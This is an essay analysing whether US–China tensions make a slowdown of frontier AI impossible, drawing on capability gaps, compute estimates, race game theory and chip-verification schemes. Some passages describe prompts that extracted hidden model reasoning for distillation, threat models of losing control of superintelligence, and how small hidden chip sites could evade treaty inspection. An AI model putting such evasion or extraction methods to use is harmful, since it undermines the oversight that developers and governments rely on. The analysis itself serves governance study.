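# Do US–China tensions make a global slowdown of frontier AI impossible?

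## What a slowdown would mean and how far ahead the United States is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Companies in the United States and China do nearly all of that work. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). All of them depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the best chips to China.

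A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast frontier models become more capable, with a pause or halt as the extreme case. The usual objection is that the United States cannot slow down because China would not. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, and President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", as The Economist reported in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

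### Four proposals under one name

People who argue about a slowdown often have different measures in mind. The mildest is for a company to delay releasing a finished model, perhaps for more testing. Customers see progress slow, but the company can continue its research at full speed and use the unreleased model to help.

A cap on training limits the compute, counted in arithmetic operations, that a developer may use to train a model. It constrains the largest projects but still allows progress through better algorithms. A halt to superintelligence research would forbid trying to build AI that is far better than humans at nearly all mental work. Ordinary products could continue, though somebody would have to decide which research counts as superintelligence research. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has endorsed a similar but narrower limit, telling state media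 that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement.

A slowdown can also be unilateral, meaning that one country slows without a matching commitment from the other. The term doesn't specify how the country slows. The United States could delay releases, cap training or halt superintelligence research, and it could do any of these alone or by agreement with China.

Objections to one of these measures often don't apply to the others. For example, a secret Chinese training run would defeat a shared cap, but it has little bearing on whether an American company can reasonably spend three more months testing a finished model.

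### What the word "impossible" commits its users to

The claim that US–China tensions rule out a slowdown assumes that each side gains by racing whatever the other does, that neither side could detect or stop cheating on a limit, and that the two governments are unwilling to slow down.

The premises depend on one another. If each country gains by racing, a bare promise to slow down is worth little, but inspection and penalties could change those incentives, so the first premise depends on the second. Unwillingness is different because it describes governments' current positions. 1news.az's *US, China and artificial intelligence*, a summary of an Economist article from May 2026, reported that neither side was ready to slow its own development for fear of ceding an advantage. That may well be accurate, but it describes opinion in a single month.

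Saying that a slowdown is impossible is a much stronger claim than saying that it is unlikely or that the two countries haven't agreed to one yet. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Economist that he expected little beyond a statement of principles from the two leaders' September meeting, and that more "might also need some accident or crisis". His forecast is pessimistic, but it leaves room for more after a crisis. Anyone who calls a slowdown impossible has to argue that it would fail even then. A single workable arrangement, under conditions that could plausibly arise, would refute that argument, even if a slowdown remained unlikely.

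How strong the premises are depends a good deal on one quantity, the size of the American lead.

### The lead in capability

Analysts usually give the US lead in months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, explains that this figure normally measures how long ago the United States had AI as capable as China's is now. For a slowdown, it is more useful to estimate how long China will need to reach today's American level, because that is how long China would take to catch up if American work stopped. Nearly all published numbers are of the first kind, however, and the second requires a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

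Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into a single index of capability, found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The data run to about December 2025.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built to reason through problems in steps. It was open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published its trained parameters and anyone could run or alter it. DeepSeek had put the cost of training the underlying model at only $5.6 million. According to Just Security, commentators called the release a Sputnik moment. A Stanford analysis cited by TIME found that more than half of the researchers responsible had never left China to study or work. R1 made it harder for Americans who favoured a slowdown to argue with confidence that chip restrictions had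 given the United States time to spare.

People drew opposite lessons from R1. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that it showed Chinese firms could build advanced models despite the restrictions. The essay also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in May 2025 that DeepSeek had been over-hyped and might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited compute. Clark's view implies that the restrictions were working. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, later tested DeepSeek's models and found them still behind the best American ones.

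Measurements since then have put the gap at roughly four to eight months. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December. On cyber tasks, it matched an Anthropic model released four months earlier, in February.

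In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. On Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, building the part of a website that visitors see. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months.

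The gap looks narrower when expressed as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% on a user-preference ranking, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at around 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

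These numbers and the gaps in months can both be right, because percentages shrink when tests become too easy. The scores that CAISI recorded for GLM-5.2 and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, make the point better than any argument:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
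| Rewriting software in another programming language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so the gap there nearly disappears. The American models score nearly twice as high on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private so that no developer can train on it. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between two recent Anthropic models at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Anthropic model.

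CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, so a sceptic might discount its numbers. Epoch AI, which has no such tie, estimates an even shorter lead. It found that the best open-weight models, a group in which Chinese developers are prominent, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A fair estimate for late 2026 is four to nine months, depending on the task, but this covers only models that outsiders can test. Unreleased models in either country could make the true gap longer or shorter.

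### The lead in compute

The gap in hardware is much larger. The Economist's September article put China's computing power at one-seventh of America's, without giving a source. The closest published figures are in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), a ratio of roughly seven to one. Epoch AI published this on 27 October, five weeks after the article, so the article must have had another source.

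Other estimates differ mainly in what they count. At the low end, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips. Smuggling is not a rounding error. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 "H100-equivalents" had reached China illegally by then, about a third of the country's whole stock. (An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the same peak arithmetic speed as one H100, an Nvidia chip.)

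The most detailed count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and foreign data centres that Chinese firms use over the internet. It estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide. This is also close to one-seventh, but here the fraction is of the world's compute. About a million of the 2.8 million are abroad. Excluding those, China has about 9% of the world total, close to what Epoch AI found. If they are included, China can use roughly a fifth as much compute as the United States has, based on Epoch AI's figure for the American share. ChinaTalk's estimate ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so all these fractions are rough.

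The US lead seems to be growing, though its size is less clear. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China has perhaps a seventh of the United States' compute but is only about half a year behind. How it manages this is now as much a political question as a technical one.

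### Distillation and the accusation of September 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are the most useful, because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. Distillation costs far less than discovering the same abilities by experiment. Companies openly use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, but using it on a competitor's model is disputed when the competitor forbids it.

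In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The White House made a similar accusation in April, a month before Trump travelled to Beijing (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accused Moonshot of pulling millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models for its Kimi series, and Z.ai of extracting billions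 of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by the middle of 2026. They described resellers who hid where requests came from, and prompts that got a model to write out reasoning its maker meant to hide. They also criticized DeepSeek's widely cited cost figure of $5.6 million for leaving out the cost of the data obtained this way. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

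China's commerce ministry defended distillation as standard industry behaviour and threatened retaliation if Washington punished the companies. The foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. That response is somewhat at odds with the commerce ministry's defence, because it comes close to denying that distillation mattered.

The main dispute is over how much China's progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of its apparent progress does. Analysts who spoke to Osmonbekov (2026) for *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* pointed to engineering. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group said that Chinese laboratories, short of chips, had found algorithms that cut the computation needed for attention about tenfold.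 Attention is the step in which a model relates each piece of a text to all the others, and it requires much more computation as texts get longer.

The American evidence shows that companies copied a great deal from American models. It cannot show how much the copying improved their own models, because that would require training the same model without the copied answers. Burke's explanation is also incomplete, because an attention step that needs less computation explains low running costs better than it explains new abilities. Copying and the more efficient attention step probably both contributed. Copying alone does not easily explain why Kimi K3 beat the newest American models at front-end coding.

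How much Chinese developers depend on distillation affects what a slowdown would do to the American lead, though their accusers seldom mention this. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, Chinese progress depends on a steady supply of new American models to copy. An American company that held back its next model would then hold back its imitators too, and a unilateral slowdown would shrink the American lead by less than the length of the pause. If Chinese laboratories rely mainly on their own algorithms, they would keep advancing during the slowdown and close the gap. The claim that Chinese AI is a copy is therefore hard to reconcile with the warning that China would race ahead as soon as the United States paused.

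### Why a small gap and a large gap both cause trouble

A six-month American halt could use up all of a six-month lead. This is the strongest reason to think the United States cannot slow down alone, and it gets stronger as the lead shrinks. The compute gap weakens it somewhat. A Chinese laboratory with far fewer chips that has matched last winter's American model might still be unable to build next winter's on the same schedule, with no one ahead to learn from.

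A large gap creates the opposite problem, because a freeze at present levels would preserve America's lead and give China good reason to refuse. The Economist notes that China has long resisted bilateral talks in fields where it believes it is behind, and that it suspects safety talk is a pretext for keeping America's edge. Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal a ploy to delay China. The accusation had some basis, since he also wanted to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on distillation.

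As the American lead narrows, it becomes riskier for the United States to slow down alone, but China may become readier to discuss a joint slowdown. An adviser to the Chinese government told The Economist that Beijing might no longer feel the need to tie AI talks to chip supplies, now that Chinese laboratories had released a run of impressive models.

The form of a limit also affects which country it constrains. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from the same year, took 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth as many. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would have blocked Grok 4 but allowed Qwen3-Max. Beijing could accept such a cap far more easily than a freeze on capabilities, but Washington would find it harder to accept.

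## Whether each country gains by racing

A limit will not last long if each country expects to do better by breaking it. The best-known case that the United States has to race is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner first argues that superintelligence, as billions of automated scientists working day and night, could get through decades of weapons research in a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines. If AI systems began rapidly building better AI systems, known as an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months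 might be enough.

He then argues that China can compete. In 2024 its best AI chips seemed only two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal algorithms and models from American laboratories, which protected them poorly. China still makes far fewer AI chips than he thought it might, but the distillation campaigns support his broader warning that American advances would leak.

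He thinks a Chinese victory could be permanent, because a dictator whose police and soldiers were robots programmed to obey would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising.

The final step in Aschenbrenner's argument is about safety, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a slowdown is impossible. He accepts that developers may struggle to control superintelligence and may need to stop for about six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He argues that a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but a country two months ahead couldn't. His case for racing now therefore implies that a leader with a long enough lead could slow down later on its own. By his standard, the present American lead is too short for that.

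He calls an early safety treaty "fanciful" because, if a few months decide everything, either party could win by starting a secret crash programme. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were more stable, he says, because they left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He would instead wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules.

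The weak point is the period before that offer. A government that expects to lose for good has a strong reason to attack while it still can, and Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) count war as one of three dangers of racing, along with being overtaken and losing control of the AI. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was in an intelligence explosion.

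American commissions and investors have made similar arguments. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for the Pentagon to increase its AI spending fivefold to meet the Chinese challenge, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

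### Grace's reply

Two years before Aschenbrenner published this argument, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputed its main assumption. Weapons in an ordinary arms race belong to whoever builds them, but Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the builders of a very powerful AI might lose control of it, in which case arriving first gains them nothing. Going fast can then be a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. She argues that the value of speed depends on how likely loss of control is, and that people who talk about an arms race tend to skip that calculation.

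Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She imagines several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get one. The horses may contain treasure or soldiers. A city cannot learn what is inside the horses by watching other cities haul them in, so seeing others do it is a poor reason to hurry.

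In one of Grace's numerical models, a country faces a rival that puts all its effort into speed. Unsafe AI carries a 7% chance of catastrophe and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. If the country puts all its effort into safety, its chance of finishing first drops from 50% to zero. In the model, it should still choose safety if half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, because a safer AI built by the rival is worth more than a 50% chance of building an unsafe one itself. Grace admits that the model is crude. The result also depends heavily on the rival using the safety work, which a hostile or hurried rival might not do.

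A common objection to any pause is that it could increase the eventual danger. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms, so developers could jump several steps at once when the pause ended, with little chance to study the systems in between. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes, argues that restraint by the leading developers only delays the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide.

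Grace only partly answers the objection. She argues that a slowdown can limit chip production and sales as well as training, which would leave less unused compute when it ends. She also thinks a delay of a year or two is valuable in itself, because safety research would continue and public opinion and relations between governments could change. She knows of no decisive analysis either way. The objection is strong against a pause that lets chip stocks build up and weaker against one that limits them, although algorithms would keep improving in both cases.

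Some people would rather save the delay for later, when there are more advanced systems to study, as in Aschenbrenner's plan for a six-month stop. But speed also hinders safety research before then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

### A game with different levels of risk

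A simple game shows where Aschenbrenner and Grace disagree. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or to slow. If both slow, each gets 50. If one races alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and gets 50 on average. If either or both race, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case each gets −100 instead of the payoffs above. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

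At a risk of 10%, a lone racer can expect a payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100, or 80. The table gives the other results, calculated the same way, and lists the payoff from slowing before the payoff from racing.

| | 10% risk | 40% risk | 40% with one racer, 70% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other side slows | 50 or 80 | 50 or 20 | 50 or 20 |
| If the other side races | −10 or 35 | −40 or −10 | −40 or −55 |

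At 10%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 35 each, although each would get 50 if both slowed.

At 40%, each country does best by doing what the other does, so neither has a reason to cheat on a slowdown it expects the other to keep. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. With these payoffs, a government should slow down if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same, so it needs reassurance, which verification might provide, more than it needs threats.

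The game changes from one kind to the other when *p* is 25%, because a country that races alone then expects 100 − 200*p* = 50, the same as it would get from mutual restraint.

In the last column, a second racer adds to the danger, perhaps because each side cuts more corners when the other is close. This is the only case in the table in which a country should slow down even if its rival races. The second racer has to add a lot of risk for this to hold. If the chance of catastrophe is 40% with one racer, it must be more than 60% with two.

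Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that nearly half of the 550 or more AI researchers she had surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. At 10%, the game in the table is a prisoner's dilemma, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument. But the 25% threshold for a stag hunt assumes that a catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good. If it is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is nine times as bad, to 5%. Someone who thinks extinction is that much worse could therefore accept the researchers' probabilities and still conclude that the countries are in a stag hunt.

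People also disagree about how bad it would be to lose. Vice President JD Vance has worried that an American pause could leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." If he is right and losing is as bad as a catastrophe, the loser gets −100 instead of 0. Racing is then the best reply to a racer at any risk short of certainty, so neither country gains by slowing alone. But if China slows, the United States still does better by slowing too whenever the risk is above 25%, so a mutual slowdown remains possible even if losing to China would be that bad.

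Differences of belief are a bigger obstacle. If Washington puts the risk at 10% and Beijing puts it at 40%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will race as well. To avoid a race, both governments have to believe the danger is high, and each has to know that the other believes it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to remove the prisoner's dilemma in a similar table. They lower the payoff when both countries race, because of the risks, and the payoff to a lone racer, because theft and sabotage could stop it from dominating the other. A lone racer then gets 3, the same as under mutual restraint, while a country facing a racer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs it still never does worse than holding back and sometimes does better. Their case therefore needs the further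 steps they propose, such as sanctions that lower the payoff from racing.

### How rivals' knowledge affects safety

Besides choosing whether to race or slow down, countries can choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

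A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. (The game above has an enmity of 0.5, because losing is halfway between winning and disaster.) The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

More enmity makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. Knowledge can also raise the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the model's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. But when enmity is low and capability counts for little, open knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

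When all teams have full information, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lead increases safety. A country can also achieve the same safety by reducing enmity. In the example, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

With five teams instead of two, the figure rises to 67%. This matters because several American companies are competing at the frontier. An American developer with another close behind can slow down only a little before losing its lead, whatever China does.

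The result about knowledge need not count against inspections, because Armstrong and colleagues modelled knowledge of how capable a rival is, not of whether it is keeping a promise. An inspector could confirm that a country is respecting a limit without revealing how close it is to catching up. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and therefore to reach an agreement.

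Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so a reckless team in second place does no harm. In reality, teams that are behind may be more dangerous than the model assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, linked being behind to unsafe choices. A long American lead might therefore make the United States more careful but China less careful.

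### Whether there is a prize to win

In the game, a country that races alone wins everything. Several scholars think this is wrong. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the two countries are competing in many fields at once, including models, chips, technical standards and robots, and that an advantage in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. He still sees the countries as rivals, but expects each to lead in some fields. Six months earlier, Kahl and Mitre had counted at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

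Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that leads in AI don't last because the knowledge spreads to competitors. OpenAI didn't disclose how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. A country that speeds up can therefore speed up its competitor too. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* compares AI with the atomic bomb, on which the US had a monopoly for four years.

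A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If a country racing alone could expect 70 and the other 30, the game would become a stag hunt at about 12% instead of 25%.

Self-improving AI is the main reason to doubt this view. Arbel and Tokson admit that it could produce a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to let others catch up. Rendall and colleagues are less sure and think AI's large role in writing AI software may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Even a brief lead could matter if the leader used it to disarm its rival, and four years is a long time by Aschenbrenner's reckoning.

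Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also call the competition a stag hunt, but their reason is economic. One country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it. This holds for commercial AI but not for military superiority, which two countries can't both have over each other, so they don't answer Aschenbrenner's argument.

### Whether talk of a race causes one

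Many of these critics believe that race talk is self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which each country arms to protect itself, looks aggressive to the other and so provokes it to arm further. In a stag hunt, suppose a government should slow only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to slow. Speeches about winning can push its estimate below 50%, and both countries then race even though both would have preferred restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would change nothing because both would race anyway. The claim that talk causes the race therefore depends on the risk being high enough, or the prize small enough, to make the game a stag hunt.

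The political commentator Richard Hanania applied the idea to Aschenbrenner. He argued that Chinese officials often adopt Western ideas about what matters, so if Washington treated AI mainly as a national security issue, Beijing would probably follow. Aschenbrenner acknowledged the problem in an interview and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him.

There is good evidence that companies have used competition with China as an argument for their own purposes. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety testing, and warned that it would let China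 take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. Some company heads changed their position in 2026.

This record shows that race talk was useful to the companies. It doesn't show that the talk was false, or that it changed anything in Beijing. (Transformer's main funder also supports work on AI risk, so the outlet isn't a neutral party.)

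The rivalry also predates most of the talk about it. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans grew alarmed. When Pascal and Hwang (2019) objected to the phrase "arms race" in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* in December 2019, a presidential candidate had already used it in a televised debate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the competition as a fact and describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers. Actions have mattered as well as words, and American chip restrictions would have alarmed Beijing whatever anyone had called them.

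But the 2017 plan aimed for leadership in a broad industry, whereas Aschenbrenner describes a race for a decisive weapon. China's main AI strategy, known as AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore paths to general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI, but according to Transformer the state has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, as a national project would require. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A secret programme could prove them wrong. On the public evidence, American talk didn't create the rivalry, but it could still help turn an industrial competition into a race for superintelligence.

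There is little direct evidence of that effect. The White House opened its July 2025 AI plan by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time. A Chinese participant there said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

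## Whether a limit could be checked and enforced

Even if the race is a stag hunt, Washington and Beijing won't trust each other's promises to slow down. An agreement would therefore need a way to detect cheating and penalties severe enough to deter it.

### Why proposals count chips

Training a model takes algorithms, data, electricity and chips, and inspectors could in principle track any of them. Algorithms and data are easy to hide because they take up very little space, and electricity has many other uses. Inspectors can account for AI chips with much less intrusion into other activities, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

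Few companies can make the best chips. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe these bottlenecks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They think a rival supply chain would be hard to build in secret, though China already has its own, which produces some notable AI chips.

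### From declaration to inspection

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues set out, owners first declare their large groups of chips and what those chips are doing. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The chips really did the declared work.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- The declared chips did nothing else on the side.
- Nobody has left a large group of chips out of the declaration.

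A cheat will go for whichever check is weakest, so the whole system is only about as good as that one.

Counting the chips in a known building is much easier than telling what they are computing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. One solution is to design chips that run only approved system software and keep a signed log of their activity. Another is to tap the cables between chips and compare the traffic with what the owner declared. A third is to estimate the chips' total work using power meters and similar sensors. Inspectors then rerun samples of the declared work on a trusted machine and check that the declared jobs add up to the total.

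The other three of the six "layers" rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks, so if a government used several, a cheat would have to evade each one.

Inspection could also expose secrets that a rival would like to steal, such as a company's trained parameters and code. A hardware feature called Confidential Computing could help. It lets two parties put encrypted information into a program that both have examined and get back only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. They also suggest using small computing clusters that both countries guard and that let very little information out.

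The methods that rely on people are usable now, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods need more research, and until then a determined state could probably get around them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a capable state that feared exposure. Weaker versions might take months. In the meantime, they propose stationing inspectors in data centres and switching off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't confirm. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing, so a complete halt would be simpler to verify than a partial limit, though far more expensive.

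*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Those assumptions are sensible because the two rivals would be trying to fool the system. According to a Lawfare essay that draws on a report about AI verification, verification is possible but not trivial.

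### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, so their limits are strict. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4 took about 500 times as many and Qwen3-Max about 15 times. This limit would therefore stop the leading developers in both countries, which a cap of 10²⁶ would not. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Developers could train existing models further, but only up to 10²³ operations.

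The draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these chips. They would also have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them.

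A country that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection", and inspectors would have to be given access within 24 hours of the request's approval. Penalties would start with sanctions and could rise to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, which members would agree not to treat as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

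The treaty's inspection rule has a serious flaw, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the executive council, and at first those two countries are the only members. If one refused, the other would have to decide whether the refusal justified sanctions or an attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a different obstacle, that neither government is yet worried enough to sign.

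### What inspectors would miss

Spies and satellites can spot a big data centre by its size and power use, but smaller sites are harder to find. For each site, the table gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily governments could find it and the time its chips would need for two training runs. The times are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that H100 chips work at half their top speed.

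| Chips at the site | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to match Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | Probably findable | 1 day | 19 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult to find | 4 months | 160 years |
| 16 | Very difficult to find | 2 years | 1,000 years |

A cap on the largest training runs looks fairly easy to police, because any site small enough to escape notice would take many years to break it. MIRI's limit looks harder to police, because a hidden site with 1,000 chips could break it in under two weeks. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and don't expect all of them to work on smaller projects.

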